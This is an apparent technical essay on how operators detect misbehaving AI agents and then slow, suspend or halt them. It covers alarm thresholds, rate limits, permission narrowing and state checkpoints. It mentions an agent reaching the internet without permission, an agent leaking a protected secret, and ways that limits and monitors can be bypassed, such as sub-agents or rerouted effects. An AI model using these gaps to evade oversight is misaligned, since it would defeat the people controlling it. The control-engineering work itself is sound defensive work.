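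The Pentium 4's sticky bit, which keeps a record of overheating until someone clears it, would also be useful for agents. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. If a record of unresolved alarms had been attached to the model, the people who handled the July outage might have learned of that sighting.

### When a stage is worth starting

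An operator should start a stage when

probability of misbehaviour × harm the stage would avert > cost of the stage

The probability is the chance that something is really wrong, given that the alarm has gone off. The harm includes only what this stage would prevent, so it is smaller for slowing than for suspending. The cost includes delay, lost work and the time spent reviewing the case.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to a whole stream of traffic. The operator picks the threshold that maximises *b*·R₁ − *c*·R₀ − C, where R₁ is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, R₀ is the share of harmless ones that do, *b* is the benefit of catching harmful cases, *c* is the cost of false alarms, and C is the cost of monitoring. An operator who can't quantify harm can instead set a limit on false alarms and catch as many harmful cases as possible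 within it. In practice, the number of cases reviewers can handle determines this limit, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). If they can examine 50 of 10,000 sessions a day, the alarm can flag at most about 0.5% of harmless ones.

Misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm, and the right balance between them depends on how severe the response is. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that do authorised hacking, therefore recommends two settings: one that catches most violations with few false alarms, and one that catches as many as possible before false alarms overwhelm the real ones. A staged response needs a sensitive alarm for the first threshold and a much more selective one for the second.

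### One bad session in 10,000

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and one of them is bad.

| | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad sessions caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless sessions flagged | 2% | 0.01% |
| False trips a day | About 200 | About 1 |
| Bad sessions caught a day, on average | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | About 0.45% | About 37% |

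The first alarm catches nine out of ten bad sessions, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because there are 9,999 harmless sessions for every bad one. Under the decision rule, a response to this alarm is justified only if the loss it would prevent in a bad session is at least 223 times the loss it causes. For the second alarm, the ratio is only 2.7.

To apply the rule, suppose slowing a session costs $5 and would avert $4,000 of harm if the session is bad. Suspending costs $100 and would avert $9,000. Halting costs $1,000, mostly in lost work, and would avert $9,500.

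| Stage | Cost | Expected harm averted after first alarm | Expected harm averted after second alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $5 | $18 | $1,500 |
| Suspend | $100 | $40 | $3,380 |
| Halt | $1,000 | $43 | $3,560 |

The first alarm justifies slowing the session but not suspending it. After the second alarm, all three stages pass the test, so the operator has to compare them. Halting costs $900 more than suspending but is expected to prevent only about $190 more in harm, so suspending is the better choice. Once a reviewer has confirmed that the session is bad, little of its work is worth saving, and halting is much easier to justify.

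For an agent that could do far more damage, the first alarm is enough reason to skip the slow stage and suspend the agent at once if slowing it would achieve almost nothing and suspending it would avert more than about $22,000 in damage.

The first alarm does not justify sending every case to a person. At 10 minutes each, 200 false trips a day would take 33 hours to review, and fewer than one in 200 of the cases reviewed would be real. People stop paying attention under those conditions. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of the permission requests they see, and that many stop reading them closely. The deadline on the slow stage would also suspend some 200 harmless sessions a day unless they were cleared, so most of the clearing has to be automatic.

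Anthropic's own system suggests that an automatic second check can remove most false alarms. A fast filter looks at each risky action, and a slower check that reasons step by step reviews anything the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together flagged 0.4%. However, adding the second check raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In the worked example, a second check that did as well would cut the 200 false trips to about nine, which reviewers could handle in an hour and a half. It would also lower the average catch from 0.9 to 0.8 bad sessions a day.

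The second alarm flags only one or two cases a day, so it can suspend the session at once and page a person. If every session that reaches the second threshold also passes the first, the operator automatically suspends six of ten bad sessions, slows three and misses one.

These results depend on how common bad sessions are. If only one in 100,000 is bad, the second alarm is correct about 6% of the time, which still justifies suspending. The first is correct about 0.045% of the time, which is no longer enough to justify slowing.

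### Getting the numbers from real traffic

A low error rate per action can mean a high error rate per session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the alarms are independent. Anthropic therefore makes the first response very mild: the runtime refuses the action and tells the agent to find a safer way. It stops the agent and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, it ends the process instead. The limit of 20 suits short sessions better than long ones, because false alarms alone would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average.

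Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how error rates differ when counted by action and by session. One agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to protect, and Raghav used a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to predict which call to the model would leak it. The threshold was set so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless control sessions. On new test sessions, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its flags were correct. Halting the agent at every flag would have stopped 59% of the sessions in which the agent never leaked anything.

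About 2% of the calls in that test were leaks, far more than most operators would expect. If one call in 10,000 were a leak, about 0.15% of the same probe's flags would be correct. Benchmark figures for how often an alarm is correct therefore don't apply to a real service until they are adjusted for how rare the bad cases are there.

A threshold strict enough to stop only about one harmless session in twenty caught 10 of the 38 leaking sessions. Raghav recommends using two thresholds, a lenient one on each call to trigger a closer look and a strict one on each session to halt the agent. The strict threshold has to be set using harmless traffic that the detector has not trained on. When Raghav set it using the training sessions, it stopped 29% of harmless test sessions.

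Raghav also tried halting the agent only when the probe and a text-based check agreed, and this caught no more leaks at the same rate of false stops. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether one stricter check would have done as well as two. Raghav advises giving the second reviewer different information, such as the agent's draft reply.

Some monitors can't supply a usable second threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its highest score to 0.5% of harmless sessions, no threshold that flags anything can bring the false-alarm rate below 0.5%. The second alarm in the worked example needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. An operator would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

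An average can also hide a group of users who get most of the false alarms. A company's security team, for example, may set off the alarm every day because its ordinary work resembles an attack. Gao notes that a false-alarm limit over all traffic doesn't guarantee the same limit for each kind of work, and that operators can set a separate limit for each.

Miss rates are harder to establish than false-alarm rates because nobody has a full list of the bad sessions. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended real traffic. An operator should check that the chosen response still makes sense if the alarm catches half as many bad sessions as expected.

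### Setting off the protection on purpose

Dadvar and Skadron (2005), in *Potential Thermal Security Risks*, showed that an attacker can use a processor's overheating protection to slow down its owner's computer. They attacked a Windows XP desktop with a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4, using only software. One program could turn off the fans, and others kept the processor as busy as possible to generate heat. At room temperature, the heat-generating programs never triggered the throttle while the fans were running, but they did when the fans were off, and the computer lost about half its performance.

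The attack could also force the computer to reset. With the fans off, the chip reached its cutoff in about 40 minutes, or about 5 minutes if Dadvar and Skadron disabled throttling first. A computer set to run the heat-generating program at startup would reset repeatedly. The abrupt resets occasionally corrupted the file system, which then had to repair itself. Dadvar and Skadron could force a reset even from an ordinary user account, because a popular fan-control driver had overly loose permissions. They described their results as early and qualitative, and knew of no real attacks of this kind.

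Anyone who can trigger an agent's alarm can use the agent's protection to deny service to others in the same way. A customer-service agent reads messages from strangers, and one suspicious-looking message might cause the runtime to suspend the agent for every customer. At the costs in the worked example, 500 deliberate alarms a day would cost the operator $2,500 if each one slowed a session, and $50,000 if each one suspended it. An alarm that outsiders can easily set off should therefore trigger only a low-cost response, such as slowing the session.

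Removing the slow stage would be a poor defence. Disabling the throttle made the forced reset come eight times sooner, and if an agent has no usage limits, an attacker can run up the operator's bill, an attack Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "Denial of Cash".

Dadvar and Skadron suggested "fair heating", in which the operating system identifies the program producing the heat and slows it, so that the others keep their share of full-speed time. An operator of agents can likewise trace an alarm to a user or document and restrict that source while other sessions continue. Anthropic's coding agent already makes this separation to some extent. When a web page appears to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, the system adds a warning to the page's text and lets the agent continue. The classifier that refuses actions never reads the page, so a hostile page can't use up the 20 refusals unless the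 agent acts on it.

They also wanted a cutoff that no software could disable, and hardware that overrides dangerous fan settings, because they assumed an attacker might already control the operating system. The equivalent for an agent is to keep the meters, thresholds and alarm records where neither the agent nor anyone sending it messages can change them.

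## Slowing an AI system or narrowing what it may do

When the first alarm goes off, an operator can slow the agent down or narrow its permissions. A slowed agent can still do everything it could do before, only less often, while an agent with narrower permissions works at full speed but can do fewer things. A processor's throttle only slows the processor down.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it still lets through |
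|---|---|---|
| Fewer model tokens a minute | The cost of running the model | Any action that takes few tokens |
| Fewer tool calls a minute | Load on other systems, and harm that adds up over many calls | A single damaging call |
| A smaller share of processor time and memory | Crowding out other users' work | Harm that needs little computing |
| A cap on sub-agents | Runaway multiplication | Whatever the existing agents do |
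| Read-only access | Deleted or altered data | Reading secrets, and leaking them |
| Simulated actions | Effects on the outside world | Harm through any tool nobody has simulated |
| Human approval for chosen actions | Irreversible mistakes of the chosen kinds | Harmful actions missing from the list, and careless approvals |

Slowing an agent suits runaway compute use, while narrowing what it may do suits suspected harmful actions, including a single irreversible action that slowing would only delay. Slowing makes the agent finish late, but narrowing may prevent it from finishing, because an agent with read-only access can't repair a database, for example. Narrowing also does little to reduce cost, since an agent in a loop can use as much compute reading files as editing them. If the alarm doesn't show which problem the agent has, the operator can limit the agent to a few calls a minute and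 also require approval for anything that deletes data or spends money.

### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is an algorithm called the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to act, unrelated to the word fragments a language model reads, so "permits" is the clearer word here.

1. The bucket starts full, with a fixed maximum number of permits.
2. The runtime adds permits at a steady rate and discards any that don't fit.
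3. Each tool call uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the call waits for the next permit, or the runtime refuses it.

Suppose the bucket holds 20 permits and gains one every 6 seconds, or 10 a minute. The agent gets stuck in a loop and tries to make one call a second. (Examples in this section use invented figures unless they name a source.)

| Time | Permits added so far | Calls made so far | Permits left |
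|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 s | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 24 s | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 30 s | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 s | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The agent runs at full speed for 24 seconds and then has to wait 6 seconds for each call. Starting from a full bucket, it can make at most 20 + 10*t* calls in *t* minutes. That is 620 in an hour, compared with 3,600 without a limit. The bucket is gentler than a flat limit of one call every 6 seconds, because it hardly slows an agent that makes a short burst of calls when it opens a new project.

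A bucket like this can always run as an ordinary rate limit. To start the slow stage, the runtime cuts the refill rate, for example to one permit every two minutes, 5% of the normal rate. It also has to empty the bucket, because otherwise an agent that has made few recent calls could make 20 more at full speed after the alarm.

The runtime can require more permits for some calls than for others, for example one for reading a file and five for starting a sub-agent. Sub-agents should draw permits from their parent's bucket, for the same reason that they need a shared spending meter.

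### Linux's two memory limits

The Linux operating system can already slow programs that use too much memory, and kill them if their use keeps growing. It can place programs in control groups and measure and limit each group's total memory use. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, each group has a lower limit called `memory.high` and a hard limit called `memory.max`. When a group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel (the core of the operating system) slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. Exceeding `memory.high` never causes the kernel to kill a process, and in extreme conditions usage can rise past that limit. If usage reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't reduce it, the kernel calls its out-of-memory killer, which ends processes in the group.

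Slowing a process doesn't free the memory it already holds, so the Linux kernel also reclaims memory. The documentation recommends `memory.high` when an outside program watches the group. The slowdown gives that program time to grant more memory or end the job. The best use of slowing an AI agent is likewise to gain time for a decision.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies these limits to coding agents. The software puts each shell command in its own control group, so it can slow a test run that uses a lot of memory separately from the agent that started it. As memory runs short, the software delays the command's requests for more, then freezes the command, and avoids killing it if possible.

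The test replayed memory recordings from three agent sessions at 50 times normal speed. Together the sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the software, the kernel killed one of the three processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority process took only 2.8% longer. This is good evidence that slowing can replace killing when memory is short, but a recording can't react to a delay as an agent would.

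### Narrowing permissions in stages

MI9, the control framework from Barclays, contains an agent by narrowing what it may do. None of its four levels of containment lowers the agent's rate of action. The first adds closer monitoring and requires a person to check high-risk decisions. The second blocks new plans until someone has reviewed the agent, which is little help if the current task is the harmful one. The third can replace tools with safer versions, such as read-only access, instead of withdrawing them. The fourth isolates the agent and gives it simulated tool results.

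An agent doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent gets closer monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It loses access to tools if it touches a financial instrument it isn't authorised to trade, and is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. MI9 also scores agents on autonomy, adaptability and how much they remember between sessions, and contains agents with high scores more aggressively for the same violation.

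The evidence for these levels is weak. Wang and colleagues used language models to write the test scenarios, generate the logs and calculate the scores. In these tests, MI9 blocked 58% of attempts, while the two set-ups compared with it blocked 11.6% and 2.0%, although they detected 94% and 69% of violations. The tests didn't involve restricting a live agent, and the results aren't broken down by level, so the choice and order of the levels rest on design argument.

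*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) offers a larger set of responses. One part of the system (a "plane") evaluates each step the agent proposes, and four others enforce the decision through the network, identity checks, the machine and the data. Besides allowing or refusing a step, the system can interrupt the agent in six ways, which Tallam calls interruption primitives.

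| Interruption | What happens | What the runtime needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until some condition is settled | A way to capture its state and resume |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised agent decides | A queue for pending approvals |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | Permissions that can change mid-task |
| Modify | The system rewrites the action, for example by replacing an account number with a code | A way to substitute one action for another |
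| Defer | The action waits for a condition, such as a security check, until a deadline | Software that watches for the condition |
| Rollback | The system returns to an earlier state and reverses what the agent has done since | Checkpoints, and a way to undo each action |

Narrowing, modifying, escalating and deferring suit a first stage, because the agent can usually carry on afterwards. Pausing and rolling back depend on saved state, so they belong with suspension. None of these six responses is explicitly a rate limit, but a token bucket rate limiter in effect defers each action until a permit is free.

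Tallam's most useful advice on permissions is to restrict effects instead of particular tools. An agent that needs approval to email anyone outside the company could instead add an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar invitation would send them the details. An agent that needs approval for large refunds could issue several small credits. Tallam would require approval for any action that sends information outside the company or pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses. This works only if someone has correctly listed what every tool can do, which is hard for a tool as general as a shell.

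Tallam tested the part of the system that makes decisions. This part computed the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, in which one agent passes some of its permissions to another. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to gain permissions that the delegating agent didn't have. Decisions averaged about 5 to 15 millionths of a second, so the decision itself would not noticeably slow an agent.

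The test used simplified models of the agent and the four enforcement planes. Tallam's broader claims, that the six interruptions cover every need and that the architecture would stop attacks on working agents, are design arguments, and Tallam says a full test is still to come. Another practical obstacle is that few runtimes allow a check when the agent forms its plan, although all allow one just before an action takes effect.

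### Slowing the smallest unit that contains the problem

An operator should restrict one tool before a whole agent, and one agent before a whole fleet, provided the smaller unit contains the problem. A well-known result from processor research seems to support this, but it should be interpreted carefully.

In *Temperature-Aware Microarchitecture* (2003), Skadron, Stan and colleagues simulated several ways of cooling a chip. Stopping the whole chip's clock whenever it got too hot slowed the hottest program by 27%. The slowdown was 8% when they slowed only the overheating part, usually a small store of numbers called the register file.

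The 27% and 8% figures are not comparable, because the 27% is for one program under a simple on-off clock stop, while the 8% is an average over several programs with a controller that adjusted how strongly to slow the hot part. When a similar controller managed the whole chip's clock, the average slowdown on the hottest programs was 11.6%, so the advantage of slowing only the hot part was much smaller than it first appears.

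The 2004 journal version of *Temperature-Aware Microarchitecture* reported that the earlier chip-wide controllers had been set too strong. With that corrected, slowing one part did slightly worse than slowing the whole chip, because the other parts soon had to wait for the slow one. Moving work from the hot register file to a spare one did much better. It reduced performance by 11.2%, compared with 27–36% for the chip-wide methods, but two of the nine programs still needed a chip-wide fallback at least 90% of the time.

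Slowing one part of an AI system helps only if the rest can carry on without it. If a coding agent uses its shell at every step, the whole agent slows down when the runtime slows the shell. Customers' sessions are usually independent, so slowing one of 10,000 leaves the others at full speed. The case for slowing a single session is therefore much stronger than the case for slowing a single tool.

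The unit that the runtime slows also has to be large enough to include an agent's sub-agents, because otherwise the agent can hand them the work. MI9's design addresses this by extending a parent's restrictions to its sub-agents.

The simulations also show that an imprecise sensor can cause much of the slowdown. The controlled clock stop slowed the processor by 11.6% with sensor noise, but by only 3.6% without the noise and with the slightly higher trip point this allowed. An operator whose agents are often slowed unnecessarily may gain more by improving the alarm than by improving the throttle.

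### How a mild response can do harm

Slowing can make an agent repeat its actions. Suppose an agent gives up on a payment after 30 seconds without an answer. If the throttle holds the payment for 40 seconds, the agent sends it again and the customer is paid twice. The runtime can prevent this by giving each payment an identifier, so the payment system carries it out only once, and by cancelling calls the agent has abandoned.

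Repeated calls also use up the agent's allowance. If the throttle allows three calls a minute and the agent sends every call three times, it completes only one new task each minute. Telling the agent how long to wait helps, and so does lengthening the gap after each failed attempt.

Some repeated calls are normal, since programmers also rerun a test after each change. Zheng and colleagues found at least three shell commands in a row running the same test in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and in 108 of 111 with another. The longest series had 56 commands. An alarm triggered by repeated calls therefore needs a threshold based on real coding work.

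A slowed agent can miss deadlines, which can trigger the next stage. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a manager-level agent has to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds, or MI9 may record a violation. If the throttle also slows the approving agent, the approval comes too late and the runtime may impose a stricter response to a delay it caused. Operators should check for such time limits before slowing anything, and should exempt actions that make things safer, such as cancelling an order or releasing a locked record.

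An agent may also mistake a delay for a fault in its own work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share computers in *TideSand*, including agents that try to make programs run faster. If such an agent asks for ten processor cores and gets six, its program runs slowly and it may blame the code. When the team let agents compete for resources, some of the agents' final scores on these tasks rose and others fell.

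Li and colleagues address this by delaying a tool call before it starts, then running it with all the resources it is likely to need. Their software holds back the model's reply until the computer has room, so the wait looks to the agent like a slow model. This cut the error in the agents' scores 19-fold compared with ordinary resource sharing. Although the aim was to save money rather than contain misbehaviour, the result comes from working agents and is a good reason to throttle between actions, as a token bucket does. The wait probably passes for a slow model only when it is short, since an agent held to one call every two minutes can check a clock.

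Telling the agent about the limit is another way to avoid confusion. When Zheng and colleagues' software has to kill a command, or has slowed it beyond recovery, it sends the agent a message that gives details such as peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. This is sensible for runaway compute use, but they tested the software on replayed recordings, which couldn't show whether agents follow the suggestion.

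Finally, a mild response can become permanent because nobody finds it disruptive enough to fix. A team might work around it by starting a second agent, which doubles the rate the operator meant to allow, or by giving the agent another account with the permissions it lost. A deadline for reviewing each alarm helps with a single case but doesn't reveal an agent that reaches the first threshold every day. Linux counts how often it has slowed each group of processes for exceeding `memory.high`. An agent runtime could likewise record how often and for how long it slows each agent, so that someone fixes the cause or changes the limit.

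### What must keep running at full speed

The Pentium 4 kept handling interrupts and cache checks while its main clock was stopped. Likewise, an operator who throttles an AI agent has to exempt logging, monitoring and the channel for stop commands.

Slowing the monitor along with the agent can cancel the benefit of slowing the agent, because the response then takes longer too. Logging and monitoring at full speed should also take few resources during this stage, because a slowed agent produces less to record and check.

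Stop commands need a route that bypasses the agent's queue. If 40 calls are waiting and the throttle releases three a minute, a stop command at the back of the queue takes more than 13 minutes to arrive.

The effect of a limit also depends on where the operator applies it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a memory limit on an agent's whole container (the isolated environment it runs in) affects the runtime as well as the tools, because the kernel can't distinguish between their memory. If that runtime also writes the logs and receives stop commands, the limit slows those functions too.

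On Linux, the operator can put these services in a separate control group and reserve memory for them with `memory.min`. The kernel never reclaims this reserved memory. The reserve should be small because, according to the Linux kernel documentation, protecting more memory than is generally available can lead to constant out-of-memory kills.

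## Suspending an agent and saving its state

A paused Pentium 4 can resume without preparation because nearly everything it was working on stays on the chip. An AI agent's state is spread across the model provider's servers, the agent's own disk and other companies' systems, and some of it keeps changing after the agent stops. So an operator who suspends an agent has to decide what to do with each part separately.

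The table covers all three stages. A lock is a reservation that stops others from changing a record while the agent works on it.

| Part of the state | Slow | Suspend | Halt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and version | Leave | Leave, and note the version | Leave, and note the version | Other agents use the same weights, and a newer version may continue the work differently |
| Transcript | Leave | Copy | Copy as evidence | It shows what the agent read and did |
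| KV cache | Leave | Copy or discard | Discard | It is huge, and the model can rebuild it from the transcript |
| Plans and memory files | Leave | Copy, and stop other agents from reading them | Copy as evidence, then discard | They can carry a fault into the next session |
| Running processes and files | Leave | Freeze the processes and copy both | Copy both, then end the processes | A program left running can act without the model |
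| Credentials | Leave or narrow | Suspend, or revoke if someone may have copied them | Revoke | Any program that holds one can use it |
| In-flight actions | Leave | Settle or record | Settle or record | They continue after the agent stops |
| Locks held elsewhere | Leave | Release, or hand over if the work is half done | Release, once someone has checked the record | Other people's work is waiting |
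| Sub-agents | Slow with the parent | Suspend with the parent | Halt with the parent | They can carry on the parent's work |
| Logs | Leave | Copy, and keep recording | Copy, and keep recording | Reviewers need a record that never goes backwards |

### The steps, in order

1. Block new actions. The runtime refuses every new tool call from the agent and its sub-agents, and freezes programs they have left running in the background.
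2. Settle or record in-flight actions. The runtime waits briefly for results, asks the outside service about any that are missing, and marks each action as done, not done or unknown.
3. Suspend the agent's credentials.
4. Save the checkpoint.
5. Verify the copy by restoring it on an isolated machine without credentials or network access.
6. Notify the people and systems that depend on the agent.

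Blocking comes first because the agent could otherwise change its state while the runtime is saving it. An "unknown" in step 2 is common enough to need its own rule. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, for example, neither the agent nor the runtime has confirmation of whether the money went out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a system called AID-Guard that keeps the original authorisation reserved while the outcome is unknown. AID-Guard allows one new attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect and can no longer arrive late.

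Revoking credentials comes third because the runtime may need them to find out from the payment service what happened. If the agent may have copied a password or passed it to someone, the operator should revoke it immediately and accept that a few outcomes will stay unknown.

An agent's state can be saved quickly. Conventional tools need hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to copy its files and running processes. *DeltaBox* (Dong and Du, 2026) cuts this to about 11 milliseconds by saving only what has changed, and it keeps the saved files and memory consistent with each other.

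Verification catches saved copies that look complete but won't work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks for building agents and found that the widely used LangGraph saved state that violated its own format without warning. Only AutoGen AgentChat raised an error when given tampered state.

Step 6 matters most when other systems rely on the agent for protection. Wang and colleagues point out that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk. The operator should have a replacement ready before suspending such an agent, unless the agent itself is the danger.

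As with slowing, the operator can sometimes suspend only the faulty part. The trade publication TechTarget describes a "soft pause" that suspends one problematic thread or queue of transactions while the rest keeps running.

### What checkpoints leave out

Most agent software saves only part of the state listed in the table above. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. Frameworks such as LangGraph save the conversation and the agent's progress but not its files. Coding agents such as Cline save project files but generally not running programs. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents, saves the machine's files, memory and running programs together.

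The team ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, something outside the checkpoint that mattered to the task had a different version after the restore. In 28%, the saved parts contradicted each other. For example, an agent might fix a security hole and note that the tests passed, and the restore might then bring back the note with the unfixed file. E2B had neither problem.

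These rates probably overstate the risk for a suspended agent. The agents in the experiment kept working after the checkpoint, so the restored state could conflict with newer state. If the runtime blocks new actions before saving and the machine stays frozen, anything the checkpoint missed is still on the machine. The risk returns if someone reclaims the machine and later rebuilds the agent from a partial copy.

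*TenonAgent* (2026) sets out when it is safe to give up the machine. The conversation and progress must be stored elsewhere, each action must run as a fresh process, and all files that later actions need must be in designated folders. The last action and every process it started must have finished, and the result must be recorded. If an agent fails any of these conditions, for example because it needs a server running in the background, the software keeps the machine.

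Even a complete copy of the machine doesn't capture the state of the outside world. In another test, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had been recorded but never taken. Changing the order doesn't solve this, so the outside service has to recognise a repeated request, for instance by the payment identifier described in the previous section.

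Khan found that LangGraph did not repeat finished work after an ordinary interruption but did after a crash, so using the framework's own interrupt is safer than killing the process. CrewAI repeated finished actions after restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation.

### Saving several agents at once

When agents work together by sending each other messages, a checkpoint that saves them at different moments can record a combined state that never existed. Suppose a purchasing agent has $500 and a payments agent has $200, for a total of $700. (The examples in this section use invented figures unless they name a source.) The purchasing agent transfers $100 to the payments agent. If the runtime saves the purchasing agent before the transfer and the payments agent after it, the checkpoint contains $500 and $300, which is $100 too much. If it saves the purchasing agent after the money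 is sent and the payments agent before the money arrives, the checkpoint contains $400 and $200, which is $100 too little.

The Chandy-Lamport snapshot algorithm (1985) prevents both errors by using markers, special messages that separate what an agent sent before saving its state from what it sent afterwards. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) outlines the first two of these steps.

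1. One agent saves its own state and sends a marker to every agent it can message.
2. An agent that receives its first marker saves its own state and sends out markers too, before sending anything else.
3. Having saved its state, each agent records any messages that still arrive from another agent until that agent's marker arrives. Those messages were in transit, so they belong in the checkpoint.

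In this example, money travels both ways while the agents are saving.

| Event | Purchasing agent has | Payments agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | $200 |
| Payments agent sends $50 | $500 | $150 |
| Purchasing agent saves $500 and sends a marker | $500 | $150 |
| Purchasing agent sends $100 | $400 | $150 |
| The marker arrives; payments agent saves $150 and sends its own marker | $400 | $150 |
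| The $100 arrives | $400 | $250 |
| The $50 arrives; purchasing agent records it as in transit | $450 | $250 |
| The payments agent's marker arrives, which completes the checkpoint | $450 | $250 |

The checkpoint contains $500, $150 and $50 in transit, which adds up to $700. It can't include the $100 twice, because the marker travelled ahead of the money and made the payments agent save its state before the money arrived.

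As *Complete CALM* (2026) notes, the algorithm works without stopping the system, so it is well suited to routine checkpoints of busy agents. When an operator is suspending a whole group anyway, it is simpler to block new messages, let those in transit arrive and then save every agent's state. Markers are still useful if the agents run on separate machines and receive the order to stop at different times. In that case, each agent should stop acting once its state is saved, or the checkpoint will lack its latest actions. The runtime should handle the markers, since a misbehaving agent can't be trusted to save its own state.

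The algorithm assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent and that nothing fails. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) proves that when components can crash independently, there is no moment at which all of them are guaranteed to have saved. The runtime should therefore accept a checkpoint only after every agent has confirmed its part, and fall back on the previous one if any confirmation is missing. The algorithm also covers only participants that handle markers, which a bank doesn't, so payments to real suppliers still need the record from step 2 of the suspension procedure.

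### The KV cache

A language model's KV cache is the closest counterpart to a processor's powered cache. For each token it processes, the model computes numbers called keys and values in every layer, and it reuses them each time it produces another token. These numbers are normally stored in the memory of the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. Some ACPI states keep a processor's cached context and others may lose it, and the operator of a suspended agent can likewise keep the KV cache or discard it.

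Losing a KV cache is less serious than losing a processor's cache, which may hold results that exist nowhere else. The model can recompute the whole KV cache by reading the transcript again. This takes time and money but loses no information, provided that the transcript is complete and the same model version is still available.

For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values) of dimension 128 in each layer, and 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, the size per token is

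2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 accounts for the model storing both a key and a value. At 100,000 tokens, the cache takes about 33 GB, while the text itself takes about 0.4 MB at four characters a token. A context of this length is ordinary for an agent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Idleness is Relative*, found median contexts of 98,000 to 124,000 tokens in records of coding sessions.

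The delays below are for 100,000 tokens on an Nvidia B200, an accelerator with 192 GB of memory. The figures for main memory and for rereading come from formulas in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) for the time needed to move or recompute the cache of a model this size, Llama 3 70B. The disk figure assumes a transfer 10 to 15 times slower than from main memory, a ratio from *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (Ding, Nishant and colleagues, 2026).

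| What happens to the KV cache | Delay on resuming | Cost during the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in accelerator memory | Almost none | 33 GB of the scarcest memory |
| It moves to main memory | About 0.5 seconds | 33 GB of main memory |
| It moves to a solid-state disk | About 5 to 8 seconds | 33 GB of disk space |
| The operator discards it and the model rereads the transcript | About 17 seconds | Under 1 MB of disk space |

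Keeping the cache in accelerator memory soon ties up more of the accelerator than any other option. The model's weights fill 140 GB of the B200, which leaves 52 GB for all users' KV caches, and one suspended agent's cache would occupy 63% of that. Holding this share for 27 seconds uses as much accelerator capacity as spending 17 seconds to rebuild the cache, so if a reviewer takes ten minutes, rebuilding uses far less.

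The delays in the table are calculations that assume nearly ideal hardware. In measurements, restoring the saved state from main memory is usually much faster than recomputing it, but how much faster varies.

- Ding and colleagues, who work for the chip company Marvell and are proposing a memory product of their own, loaded a 70-billion-parameter model's cache from main memory 2.7 to 51.4 times faster than the model could recompute it. The advantage grew with the length of the text.
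- *Building py-kvcache* (2026) reports a range of 2.2 to 32.8 times for long documents.
- *TokenCake* (2025) found recomputing 28.5 times slower with a 14-billion-parameter model, although it still took only 1.8 seconds.

Loading a saved cache from slow storage can take longer than recomputing it. With a small 8-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues found that loading from disk could take more than twice as long. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) found that, for 16,000-token prompts, loading from main memory was only slightly faster than recomputing, and fetching from a single remote store was 2.7 times slower. Results also depend on the accelerator. In *EfficientAgent* (2026), moving caches to main memory made the same coding work faster on one type of accelerator, slower on another and no faster on a third.

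*Tutti* (2026) reports that reusing a cached prompt cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, so rereading the transcript can cost ten times as much as loading the cache. The extra cost is small for one agent, but if a false alarm suspends 1,000 agents, rereading their transcripts would take nearly five hours of accelerator time, or about three minutes on 100 accelerators doing nothing else.

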